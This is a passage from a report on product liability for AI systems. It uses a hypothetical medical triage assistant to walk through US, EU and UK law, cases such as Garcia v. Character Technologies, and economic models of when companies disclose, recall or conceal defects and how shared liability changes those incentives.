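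Courts have not settled whether digital technology counts as a product. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University found that the same online gambling application was a product in one state but not in another, according to a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026). Duffourc also argues that even where a court accepts AI as a product, the usual tests fit it badly, because they examine a product's fixed condition and an AI system has something closer to behaviour.

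If the triage assistant is a product, the patient can allege a design defect, a warning defect or both. For a design defect, many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The patient might propose a filter that sends anyone with breathing trouble to hospital. In other states, the test is whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers expect. A product has a warning defect if a reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the seller gave none.

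Under the component-parts doctrine, a developer is not liable merely for supplying a sound general-purpose component. It is liable if the component was itself defective, or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into a product and the integration made the product defective. The doctrine therefore gives a developer some reason to limit its contact with customers. If its engineers helped to design the triage assistant, the patient could cite that help in a claim against it. But without such contact, the developer would learn less about how its model fails.

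The economic loss rule keeps most purely financial disputes out of product liability law. If the assistant is useless and the clinic group loses bookings, the group generally has to sue under its contract, where the cap applies. The rule does not bar a claim for the patient's injury. American courts also generally refuse to let a seller's disclaimer defeat an injured person's claim over a new product. They do usually enforce caps and indemnities between businesses, but some states make exceptions for gross negligence.

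### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American case to test these doctrines ended without a verdict. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to one of its characters and died by suicide. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had worked on language models, and alleged that Google had supplied technology and computing services for the app.

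In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to continue. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, not the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The claim against Google as a component manufacturer survived because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its model into the app. A claim that Google had knowingly assisted the company's wrongdoing also survived.

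The ruling shows that a claim against an upstream company can survive a motion to dismiss, which is a request to throw out a case before the parties gather evidence. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the decision does not bind other courts. Google was also allegedly much more involved than a developer that sells standard access to thousands of customers. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. They did not publish the terms, so the public does not know how Google and Character Technologies divided the cost.

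The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine raised similar claims in California in August 2025, when they sued OpenAI after his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had design and warning defects and that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the service. Because OpenAI both trained the model and ran the app, the case does not test how courts would divide liability between a developer and a fine-tuner.

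### The triage patient in an American court

The patient would probably sue the clinic group for negligence, since courts generally treat health care as a service. He could also sue the fine-tuner for negligence and, if the court treats the assistant as a product, under strict liability. To hold the developer liable, he would have to prove that the base model was defective or that the developer had substantially helped to integrate it.

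Many states have abolished or restricted the rule that lets an injured person collect everything from one defendant. Suppose a jury in such a state again holds the developer 60% responsible and the fine-tuner 40%. The developer owes $1.2 million, and the fine-tuner owes $800,000 but can pay only $500,000. The patient loses the other $300,000, which the developer would have had to pay in the EU.

The developer could then demand its $1.2 million from the fine-tuner if the contract contains OpenAI's indemnity from May 2025, but the fine-tuner has already run out of money, so the developer would still bear its full 60%. Under Anthropic's terms, the developer would usually have no such claim. If the clinic group had been negligent too, it could seek contribution from the other companies or enforce its own indemnity, which the fine-tuner's contract caps at $150,000.

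### American bills

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people could sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and breach of an express warranty. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts with deployers to limit their liability unreasonably. The EU bans companies from limiting their liability to victims, but that ban does not clearly restrict the terms companies agree with each other, as the bill would.

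Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported a bipartisan Senate push in autumn 2026 to hold both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse of the models. Supporters said this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents.

California has already passed a narrower law, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. It bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that another company was at fault, so the developer and the fine-tuner in the triage case could continue to blame each other.

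### The British consultation

In the UK, strict liability covers AI that is part of a physical product, but it remains uncertain whether it covers software sold by itself, according to *UKJT consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. A patient hurt by a faulty insulin pump that contains AI would therefore have a clearer claim than one hurt by a triage assistant on a website.

In October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed closing this gap. *Product liability* provisionally proposes defining software and AI systems as products, however a supplier delivers them. The Commission would also clarify who is liable after a substantial modification and let claimants sue more kinds of company, including online marketplaces. In cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, courts could presume a defect unless the company proved otherwise. The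 consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027. Parliament would then have to decide whether to adopt them.

These proposals mostly concern what companies owe to injured people. Within supply chains, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, expects contracts to remain the main way to allocate AI risk, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. But Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objects in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, which are often worse placed to identify risks or prevent harm. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the government has promised a separate consultation on who should be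 liable for such breaches.

### Which rules depend on what a company knew

| Rule | Does the company's knowledge matter? |
|---|---|
| EU strict liability | No, though a company can escape if nobody could have discovered the defect |
| US design defect | Partly: many states ask whether the risk was foreseeable |
| US warning defect | Yes: what the company knew or reasonably should have known |
| Negligence | Yes: what it knew or reasonably should have known |
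| US post-sale duty to warn | Yes: what it learned, or should have learned, after the sale |
| US punitive damages | Yes: usually actual knowledge or conscious disregard of a danger |

Under the Directive, a company can escape liability by proving that the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect. Courts ignore what the company itself knew, so a fine-tuner gains no defence by not testing its assistant on emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a set of written cases to find missed asthma emergencies in OpenAI's health tool, so a court would probably decide that the triage firm could have found the same flaw. For a hosted model, the relevant period also includes the time after release in which the manufacturer keeps control, so a flaw that nobody could have discovered at release may become discoverable when a researcher later publishes a better test.

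One company's silence might help another to use this defence. If the developer finds an obscure flaw through tests that only it can run, and keeps the results secret, the fine-tuner can argue that the knowledge was not accessible. That argument is much harder to make once the developer publishes the results. EU states may abolish the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify it in the public interest.

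In many US states, a seller that learns of a danger after a sale must warn of it if a reasonable seller would do so. Courts that follow the American Law Institute's widely used summary of the law consider how serious the danger is, whether the seller can identify the people at risk and whether a warning would reach them. A developer that hosts its model has its customers' email addresses and would find it hard to claim that it could not warn the triage firm, whereas one that released the weights two years ago may not know that the firm exists.

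Knowing about a defect can also increase the damages. If the fine-tuner's staff discussed the missed asthma cases in March but left the assistant running until the patient collapsed in June, their messages could support punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. If the firm had instead carelessly failed to test the assistant, the patient might recover only compensation for the same injury.

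## When does liability make a company that finds a defect stay silent?

Under strict liability, a company owes the same compensation whether or not it knew about a defect. Economic models suggest that it can still gain by hiding the defect if many victims would not otherwise find out what hurt them. An announcement would then bring claims that the company could have escaped, and the more people it has already hurt, the more it loses by speaking. The models concern drugs, cars and household goods, so applying them to AI is an inference.

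Suppose for now that one company trains the model, builds the triage assistant and offers it to patients. It bears the whole loss, so it does not have to consider how the loss would be shared with other companies.

### If every victim finds out

The company has received a dozen complaints and suspects that its assistant misjudges asthma attacks. It expects future patients to suffer $30 million of harm (F) if the assistant keeps running. Past patients have suffered harm P. A recall here means switching the assistant off and saying why, which would cost the company C in lost sales.

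If every injury leads to a successful claim, a company that stays silent pays for both past injuries (P) and future ones (F). A company that recalls the product pays P and gives up C. It owes P either way, so it recalls whenever F is greater than C. If F is $30 million and C is $20 million, a recall saves the company $10 million, however many people the product has already hurt.

Ben-Shahar (2005) uses this case as a benchmark in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* and finds that the company does what is best for society. It withdraws the product when the harm outweighs the benefit, and it pays for further tests when they are worth their cost. On this view, a company that keeps selling to protect its revenue is not necessarily acting wrongly, because the revenue reflects what customers gain from the product. If the assistant is worth more to patients than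 they pay for it, the company may withdraw it too readily, because it ignores part of what they would lose.

### If an announcement brings more claims

An asthma patient who collapses at home may blame his asthma and never think of the assistant. The traced fraction, π, is the share of the harm that leads to liability if the company stays silent. Ben-Shahar assumes that a recall raises this share to 100%, because it alerts past users and their lawyers, and juries treat it as a confession. A silent company then pays π(F + P), and one that recalls still pays P and gives up C. The company recalls only if

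πF − (1 − π)P > C.

The term (1 − π)P is the cost to the company of alerting past victims. Alerting them brings the company no benefit, since they have already been harmed.

Whether society wants a recall depends on why some of the harm goes untraced. In Ben-Shahar's model, the untraced harm has causes other than the product. Some people who took the painkiller Vioxx would have had heart attacks without it, and some asthma patients would collapse even if the assistant sent them straight to hospital. A recall therefore prevents only πF of harm, and society wants one whenever πF exceeds C. If the product instead caused all the harm and some victims failed to notice, a recall would prevent all of F, and the gap between what society wants and what the company does would be wider.

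In Ben-Shahar's version, with π at 0.8 and F at $30 million, a recall benefits society if it costs less than $24 million in lost sales. The company recalls only if it would lose less than $18 million in sales when past harm is $30 million, and less than $6 million when past harm is $90 million. The table shows these thresholds, in millions of dollars, for other traced fractions.

| Traced fraction | Society's threshold | Company's, if P = 0 | Company's, if P = 30 | Company's, if P = 90 |
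|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15 | Never recalls | Never recalls |

No one appears to have measured the traced fraction for an AI product. It could be low for a triage assistant, because harm caused by bad advice is easily mistaken for bad luck. If victims trace only half the harm, and past harm is as great as expected future harm, the company stays silent even if a recall would cost it no sales.

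The assumption that every past victim sues and wins is extreme, but a recall plausibly does raise liability for past harm. According to Ben-Shahar, no one had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the company recalled it, and close to 15,000 lawsuits followed within a year. But many claims fail. If a recall raised the share of past harm that leads to liability from 80% to only 90%, the company's threshold with $90 million of past harm would be $15 million instead of $6 million. Rules of evidence can limit the rise in liability by making the recall inadmissible.

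### Why waiting makes a recall harder

Past harm grows while the assistant keeps running. In the example with π at 0.8, the company's threshold falls by $2 million for every additional $10 million of past harm and reaches zero when past harm is $120 million.

The California Supreme Court speculated in 1974 that the longer a product stayed on the market, the greater its maker's exposure to liability would be, and the stronger the maker's motive to act. The legal scholar James Henderson expected the motive to weaken over time, because improving a product would cast doubt on all the older versions. Ben-Shahar's model supports Henderson's view.

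The motive to investigate weakens for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the asthma flaw is real. If it is real, future and past harm are $60 million each, π is 0.8, and a recall costs $30 million in sales. Without more information, neither society nor the company would choose a recall, but a conclusive test could change that.

If the test confirms the flaw, a recall prevents $48 million of harm for $30 million, a gain to society of $18 million. The chance of confirmation is one half, so the test is worth $9 million to society before the result is known. But a recall would require the company to pay past victims an extra $12 million. The company would therefore gain only $6 million from recalling a product with a confirmed flaw, and it will pay at most half that, $3 million, for the test. If past harm were $180 million, the company would not recall whatever the test showed,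 so it would pay nothing for the test.

A company that would otherwise recall its product on suspicion alone still has the right motive to test, because a clean result lets it avoid the recall.

### Fixing a flaw without announcing it

Ben-Shahar's company can prevent future harm only by a public recall. A company that hosts its own model can also patch the model and tell no one. If past harm is again $90 million, future harm is $30 million and π is 0.8, doing nothing costs the company $96 million and a recall costs $90 million plus lost sales. A silent patch costs $72 million plus the cost of making the patch, because past victims learn nothing from it.

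The company will therefore make any patch that costs less than $24 million, which is also society's threshold. Hosting removes the distortion in the decision to fix the flaw, but the company still has a reason to stay silent, because it would owe another $18 million if it also told past patients.

The company's silence does no further damage if all the past harm is complete, as the model assumes. But a patient whom the assistant told this morning to wait until tomorrow could still go to hospital today. A warning that prevented some of these injuries would also spare the company some claims, making silence less attractive than the formula implies. For most patients who received bad advice months ago, a warning would come too late.

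### Requiring companies to disclose what they know

A legislature could order companies to publish what they know about a product's risks. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) examines the effects of such an order before a sale. In the paper's model, a company can pay for a test that reveals how dangerous its product is. The paper begins with companies that have no liability for harm.

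If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and hide bad ones. This makes buyers suspicious of silent companies, but only somewhat, because a silent company may not have tested. If disclosure is mandatory, a company that tests must publish whatever it finds, so buyers conclude that a silent company has not tested. Companies then risk more by testing and lose less by not testing, so fewer of them test.

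Suppose the triage company would earn $100 million if buyers knew that the assistant was safe and $40 million if they knew that it was dangerous, and a test is equally likely to show either. Under mandatory disclosure, the company earns $65 million without testing and $70 million on average with testing, so the test is worth $5 million. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers suspect that a silent company is hiding a bad result, which reduces its earnings to $60 million. A company that tests earns $100 million if it discloses a good result and $60 million if it stays silent about a bad one. Its average is $80 million, so the test is worth $20 million.

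A company whose test costs $10 million will therefore run it only if it may hide a bad result. If the test costs $3 million, the company will run it whether or not disclosure is mandatory, but buyers will learn of a bad result only if it is. Mandatory disclosure reveals more of what companies know but can lead them to learn less, and either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure also requires a regulator that can discover whether a company has test results, and Polinsky and Shavell assume that the regulator can.

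Liability for negligence changes little in this model, because companies take the required care and so avoid paying. Under strict liability with full compensation, the two disclosure rules are equivalent, because buyers know that the company will compensate them for any loss. Bad news therefore does not deter them, and the company has no reason to hide it. The company still has some reason to test, because it needs to know its future liability to set a price.

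This result offers limited reassurance because, in the model, every victim receives full compensation and a company that discloses before a sale has no past victims to alert. Full compensation is also hard to imagine for the asthma patient, who would care about a risk of death no matter how much his family could collect.

In *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, Daughety and Reinganum assume that victims bear part of the loss, so buyers care about safety and try to judge it from the price. If the maker bears little of the loss, a safe product costs more to supply, and its maker may use a high price to signal safety even when disclosure would be better for society. A mandatory disclosure rule may then help. If the maker bears most of the loss, a safe product can cost less to supply because it leads to fewer claims, and a low price signals safety instead. Disclosure can then do harm,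 because a maker that no longer needs the low price as a signal charges more and sells less. The maker of the more dangerous product does not disclose voluntarily in either case.

Strict liability can also encourage disclosure, as Polinsky and Shavell point out in their closing discussion. If users can protect themselves, a company that pays for their injuries has a reason to tell them how. The triage company would gain by telling patients to call an ambulance when an inhaler fails, because patients who do so are less likely to have a claim against it. Polinsky and Shavell add that courts would have to deny compensation to careless users, who would otherwise have too little reason to take precautions.

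### Buying back a dangerous product

In 2000, two customers told the retailer Williams-Sonoma that they could not turn off the gas on small propane grills it had sold them. The company contacted nearly 1,000 buyers, offered each a full $200 refund and a $50 gift certificate, and got back all but two of the grills. No one had been hurt, so the recall could not lead to claims for past injuries.

Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, gives this account and also explains why companies may do less than they should even when they have no past victims. In the model, the maker learns of a danger after customers have bought the product. If the maker is not liable, it does nothing. If it is strictly liable, customers expect full compensation and have no reason to stop using the product, so the maker has to pay them to give it up.

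Suppose each grill still in use will cause an average of $100 in harm, and the values owners place on keeping their grills are spread evenly between $20 and $120. It would be best for society if the 80% of owners who value their grills at less than $100 gave them up. The company saves the most by offering $60 per grill. Only 40% of owners accept, and the company saves $40 on each of them, or $16 for every grill it sold. A higher offer would bring in more grills, but the company would also have to pay more to the owners who would have accepted $60.

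The company will run this buyback only if reaching owners costs less than $16 a grill. A buyback at $100 would be worth $32 a grill to society, but the company would save nothing because it would pay owners exactly the cost of the harm it avoided. The whole benefit would go to owners who were paid more than their grills were worth to them, and the company does not count that gain. Strict liability therefore leads companies to run too few buybacks and to offer too little in the ones they run.

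This problem applies more to a model that customers run on their own machines than to a hosted model, because the company can switch off a hosted model without the user's consent.

Courts could also change whether a company stays liable to customers who ignore a recall. According to *Product Recall and Liability* (Hua, 2011), a company that stays fully liable to them may recall too rarely. If a recall ends its liability, more customers return the product, which makes the recall more expensive and may also discourage the company from issuing one.

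### The post-sale duty to warn

Spier finds that a negligence rule can achieve the best outcome. Under this rule, the company pays for later injuries only if it failed to give a warning that was worth its cost. Customers who receive a warning bear their own losses, so in the grill example the 80% who should stop using the product do so. A warning is worth giving if it costs no more than $32 a grill, and the company gives it because it would owe $100 a grill if it wrongly stayed silent.

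For this to work, the court has to know how dangerous the product is, what customers gain from it and what it costs to reach them. Spier calls these "heroic assumptions". Under strict liability, the court needs to know only what harm occurred. In *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, a survey of the theory, Daughety and Reinganum (2010) take the cost of lawsuits into account and still rank the duty to warn first. Strict liability normally comes second, but it can be worse than no liability if lawsuits cost enough.

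The company in Spier's model also learns of the danger before anyone is hurt. If people had already been hurt, a warning would alert them too, and the company would again face the extra cost (1 − π)P. Spier acknowledges this effect but leaves it out of the model.

The American post-sale duty to warn resembles this rule. In US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the judge quoted the four conditions from the American Law Institute's summary of the law. A reasonable seller would warn after a sale if:

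- it knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- it can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they do not know of the risk;
- a warning can reach them and they can act on it; and
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The case concerned Roderick Jenks, who was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in such a fall had written to the manufacturer, Textron, asking it to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for details but apparently did not pass the letter on within the company. The judge predicted that New Hampshire's highest court would recognise the duty and allowed evidence about it at trial, without deciding whether Textron had breached it. Under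 the first condition, a company cannot safely ignore such a letter, because a court may decide that it should have known.

The duty varies by state. Spier reports that more than 30 states had adopted some version of it. New Jersey put it in a statute, according to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*. Arkansas had not expressly adopted the Institute's wording, according to a commentary on JD Supra.

A company can have a duty to warn about a defect without having a duty to recall the product. Bexis (2024), a blog by defence lawyers, explains that under the Institute's summary, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. A company that starts a recall the law does not require therefore takes on a new risk of liability. The triage company might satisfy its duty by emailing a warning,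 even if it left the assistant switched on.

The duty to warn can also weaken a company's motive to build a safe product. Spier notes that if buyers cannot judge safety before they buy, a company that can escape liability with a later warning has little reason to spend more on design. Strict liability may give companies a stronger reason to design safely in that case. A compromise would keep strict liability but exempt companies that warn, though they might then warn too often.

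### Reputation and repeat customers

The three main models leave out the effect of honesty on later sales. Spier describes earlier work by Linda Welling in which companies that expect to stay in business disclose defects to build a reputation for honesty, which increases future sales. If past harm is $90 million and a recall costs $20 million in sales, the company in Ben-Shahar's example would disclose the defect only if that reputation were worth more than $14 million to it.

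Concern for reputation can also discourage disclosure, since a recall may frighten customers away from the company's other products. A company gains much more by disclosing a flaw if it expects the flaw to become public anyway, for example through a newspaper story, than if it expects no one to notice. Patients can't easily notice that a triage assistant misjudges one emergency in a hundred. Customers who pay monthly can leave quickly, so a company stands to lose more revenue both when it is caught hiding a defect and when it announces one honestly.

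Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products where market forces and regulation are strong, because getting a dollar to a victim costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. The argument is probably weaker for a new AI medical assistant whose users cannot judge its advice.

The calculations also assume that the company can pay. If it has $50 million in assets and past harm is $90 million, a recall that brings every victim to court would bankrupt it. If it stays silent, the flaw may turn out to be harmless or few victims may trace their injuries to it, so a company close to insolvency has even more reason to wait.

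### Punishing concealment

A penalty for concealment makes silence more expensive. To cancel the distortion in Ben-Shahar's model, the expected penalty must equal (1 − π)P, the extra amount that a recall would cost the company in claims from past victims. If π is 0.8 and past harm, P, is $90 million, the expected penalty must be $18 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the actual penalty must then be $180 million, and it must increase with past harm.

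Courts could also multiply damages. Spier thinks this could encourage recalls when victims struggle to trace their injuries. Ben-Shahar argues that it would make matters worse, and proposes reducing what a company owes past victims after a recall instead. In the example, a company that recalled would pay 80% of past harm, the same share as if it had stayed silent. Victims would bear the other 20%, and the court would need to know what fraction of the harm would have been traced without a recall.

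Ben-Shahar's formula only partly supports the objection. If courts doubled all damages, the company's recall threshold would rise from $18 million to $36 million when past harm is $30 million, and from $6 million to $12 million when past harm is $90 million. At $36 million the company would recall too readily, since society's threshold is $24 million. Doubling would strengthen the motive for silence only if past harm exceeded $120 million. Extra damages that fall only on companies that recall would discourage recalls at any level of past harm.

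The expected penalty for concealing a defect can be much smaller than the cost of a recall. Toyota paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had concealed a defect that made cars accelerate unintentionally, and General Motors paid $900 million over a faulty ignition switch. Toyota's payment was about $150 for each of the roughly eight million cars it recalled. Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang (2020), in *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects*, put the cost of the recall at about $250 a car and assume a 20% chance that a later investigation would expose the cover-up. With those figures, the expected penalty was at most $30 a car.

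Cho and colleagues model a carmaker that must report suspected defects to a regulator and faces a penalty if the regulator catches it hiding one. The carmaker still hides a defect that probably exists but would do only moderate harm, because the regulator is less likely to investigate it later. If the regulator announces its investigations, as the American one does, the carmaker also hides some potentially serious defects that it is unsure about, because the announcement would reduce sales of a car that may be sound. The British regulator keeps an investigation confidential until it has confirmed a defect.

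Cho and colleagues suggest investigating confidentially when the possible harm is serious. The triage company might then report its suspicion about asthma sooner, but patients would keep using the assistant without a warning while the regulator investigated.

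## What changes when several companies share the liability?

A company that bears only part of a loss saves only part of it by announcing a defect, but it may still lose all of its own sales. Sharing the liability can therefore stop a company from disclosing a defect it would otherwise have disclosed. No published study appears to have modelled this effect on disclosure. The calculation below is this report's illustration and extends Ben-Shahar's condition for a single company. No one has tested it against data.

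### A share of the savings

Suppose a company ends up paying a fraction s of whatever the victims recover. Its liability shrinks to that fraction whether it speaks or stays silent, but it still bears the whole of C, its own cost of disclosing, which is mostly lost sales. With π again the traced fraction, F the future harm and P the past harm, it tells the public only if

s[πF − (1 − π)P] > C.

Suppose the traced fraction is 0.8, future and past harm are $30 million each, and the cost is $10 million. A company that bears the whole loss discloses, because disclosing saves it $18 million in liability, which is more than the cost. A company that bears half the loss would save only $9 million, so it doesn't disclose. Its share would have to exceed about 56% for disclosure to be worthwhile.

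The table shows how much liability, in millions of dollars, a company would avoid by disclosing a defect. The company discloses the defect only if this amount is greater than C.

| Liability share | Saving if P = 30 | Saving if P = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | −6 |
| 50% | 9 | −3 |
| 3% | 0.54 | −0.18 |

When past harm reaches $150 million, disclosure adds to the company's liability, so no share is large enough to make it disclose the defect. A small share does keep the added liability low. If the company bears 3%, disclosure would add only $180,000, and its decision would depend almost entirely on lost sales, reputation and concern for patients.

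If two companies both know about the flaw, each may wait for the other to disclose it. Suppose each bears half the loss, past harm is $30 million, and disclosure costs the company that makes it $5 million. Either company would gain $4 million by disclosing the flaw, but $9 million if the other disclosed it first.

The condition assumes that a company's share is the same for past and future harm, and that disclosing the defect does not change that share. It also assumes that every company can pay, and that a single announcement stops the harm and alerts all the victims. A liability cap breaks the first assumption because it is a fixed sum, not a fraction of the harm. Once past claims have used up the cap, the company pays nothing more under that contract for further injuries, so its share of future harm is effectively zero.

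In principle, the companies could solve this problem by bargaining. In the example with equal shares, disclosure would also save $9 million for the company that doesn't know about the flaw, so it could afford to pay the other company to disclose it. But it can't offer to pay for news of a flaw that it doesn't know exists. It would have to promise the payment before either company knows whether there will be anything to report.

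### Companies that know and companies that pay

Under the standard contracts, the developer in the triage example bears at most 3% of the patient's loss. If its staff discover the asthma flaw, it saves $540,000 by telling the public, before counting lost sales. A large developer could lose more than that if a few hospitals cancelled.

A private warning is more attractive to the developer. If it tells only the fine-tuner, and the fine-tuner quietly retrains the assistant, past victims learn nothing and the developer saves 3% of $24 million, or $720,000, which is much more than an email costs. So a developer with a small share of the liability may well tell its business partners about the flaw while keeping it from the public. If its share is zero, liability gives it no reason to do either.

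The clinic group is in the opposite position. It bears 92.5% of the loss but sees too few bad answers to recognise a pattern. Its large share is also misleading because it applies only to the group's own patients. If $30 million each of future and past harm is spread evenly over 300 similar services, the clinic group would save about $55,500 by disclosing. The developer's 3% covers all 300 services and is worth nearly ten times as much.

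This matters most for testing. A $100,000 study of how the assistant handles emergencies would cost one clinic group more than it saved, even if the study were certain to find the flaw. The 300 services together would save more than $16 million, but none of them has a reason to pay for a test that mostly protects the others.

### If concealment lifts the cap

Some contracts remove the liability cap for serious misconduct. Suppose a developer that discloses a flaw still bears 3% of the loss, but one caught hiding it loses the cap and bears 60%. Past and future harm are again $30 million each, and disclosure costs $10 million in sales.

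Disclosure then costs the developer $10.9 million in total. Concealing the defect costs $1.4 million if the concealment is never discovered and $28.8 million if it is. The developer should therefore disclose the defect if it thinks the chance of discovery is more than about 35%.

If past harm is $150 million, the developer should disclose the defect even at a chance of only about 12%. Past harm was a reason to stay silent in the basic condition, but here it is a reason to disclose, because disclosure keeps the cap in place for injuries that have already happened.

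This works only for claims between the companies, and only if the developer knows about the flaw. A developer that never tested its model would probably keep its liability cap unless a court considered that failure grossly negligent.

### Sharing the cost of a recall

The companies could agree by contract to divide the cost of the recall in the same proportions as the liability. The share s would then appear on both sides of the condition and cancel out, so each company would make the same choice as a single company that bore all the cost and liability. A developer with a 3% share would pay $300,000 of the $10 million cost and save $540,000, so it would disclose. Dividing the cost this way would not lead to disclosure when past harm is so large that disclosing adds to every company's liability.

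*Quality Improvement Incentives and Product Recall Cost Sharing Contracts* (Chao, Iravani and Savaskan, 2009) studies how a manufacturer and its supplier might divide recall costs. One example is Lenovo, which recalled overheating batteries and sent each customer a new one. At the time, neither Lenovo nor its supplier, Sanyo, knew what had caused the overheating. Detailed analysis of the cause began only after Lenovo wanted Sanyo to share the cost of the recall.

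Without a cost-sharing contract, a manufacturer may have little reason to find out which part failed, because its newer products already use a different design. Similarly, an AI developer that has already replaced a model may gain little from learning why the old one was wrong about asthma attacks, unless the answer determines who pays.

In the paper's model, each company can spend money to make its own component less likely to fail. If the manufacturer bears the whole cost of a recall, the supplier makes no effort. The manufacturer makes some effort, but less than a single owner of both businesses would.

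Chao and colleagues compare two contracts that can lead companies to make the same effort as a single owner would. Under the first, the companies analyse the cause of every recall and then share part of the cost. Under the second, they analyse the cause only if the product fails before an agreed date, and the company at fault pays for both the recall and the analysis. If the product fails later, no one investigates and the supplier pays a fixed share of the recall cost. The second contract leaves more profit because less is spent on investigations.

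The model assumes that the analysis always identifies the faulty component. This is optimistic for AI, because a flaw like the triage assistant's may arise only from the combination of base model and fine-tuning. The model covers how hard companies try to prevent defects, but not whether they disclose the ones they find.

### Safety effort in AI supply chains

Existing models of AI supply chains have the same limit. They cover how much companies spend on safety when one company builds an AI model and others adapt it.

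*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one developer sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. In the basic version, only these firms pay when the model causes an accident. The developer still has a reason to make the model safer, because firms will pay more for access to a safer one. But bargaining over the access fee leaves the developer with only part of the benefit, so it may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry.

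An appendix covers the case in which the developer is liable too. If the law only moves existing costs from the firms to the developer, the developer raises its fees by the same amount, and neither safety investment nor anyone's profit changes. For example, if the law moved $20,000 of the triage firm's expected annual accident costs to the developer, the developer would raise the fees it charges the firm from $60,000 to $80,000 a year.

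This result holds only if the total liability stays the same, the firms pay according to how much they use the AI model, and accident costs are small compared with profit margins. The developer and each firm must also negotiate the fee and the firm's own safety investment together. In the economic model, nobody has private knowledge of a flaw.

New liability has a different effect, which depends on whether safety work can reduce it. In Tsoy's model, the motive to invest in safety increases with the product of two quantities: the margin left after costs that no investment can reduce, and the accident costs that investment can reduce. If the margin is $80 per unit sold and the reducible accident cost is $2, the product is 160. A new liability of $1 that safety work could reduce raises the product to 240. A new liability of $10 that no safety work could reduce lowers it to 140, because a less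 profitable business has less reason to invest in anything.

The finding about fees probably does not apply to disclosure, because a company usually discovers a flaw after it has agreed on its prices. If the triage firm already pays the developer an extra $20,000 a year to cover accidents, the developer keeps that money whether or not it discloses the flaw, and it still avoids paying its share of the compensation for every injury that a warning prevents. The developer would lose this reason to disclose only if its fees rose automatically with the claims against it.

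*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a model to show that a safety rule that applies to only one company can make the final product less safe. In the model, a developer brings a product to some level of safety, a fine-tuner improves it further, and the two share the revenue. In a simple numerical case, the final safety level is 0.5 with no regulation, but it falls to 0.49 if a regulator requires the fine-tuner alone to reach at least 0.49.

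For example, if the two companies split the revenue equally and cannot renegotiate, each contributes 0.25 to safety without regulation. Once the law requires the fine-tuner to reach 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing, and the fine-tuner will do all the work because it still makes a tiny profit. The product's safety falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49, and the developer gains at the fine-tuner's expense.

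A rule that covers both companies can do much better. If the regulator requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the fine-tuner to reach 1, the final safety level doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each wanted the other to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do it.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. So it is uncertain whether a weak rule for fine-tuners would make AI products less safe. Both papers model minimum safety standards as well as market incentives. Minimum standards differ from liability, which makes a company pay only after harm. But the developer could reason similarly under liability. If the fine-tuner must pay for missed emergencies, the developer may leave the fine-tuner to look for them.

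### When liability reached the suppliers of implant materials

Medical implants provide the best evidence of what happens when liability moves up a supply chain. In the 1980s, the American company Vitek made a popular jaw-joint implant that contained about five cents' worth of polymer from the chemical company DuPont. Surgeons then found that the implants were breaking up and damaging bone. After Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, patients with its implants sued DuPont.

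DuPont faced 651 lawsuits over these implants, according to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019). It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from selling material for the implants.

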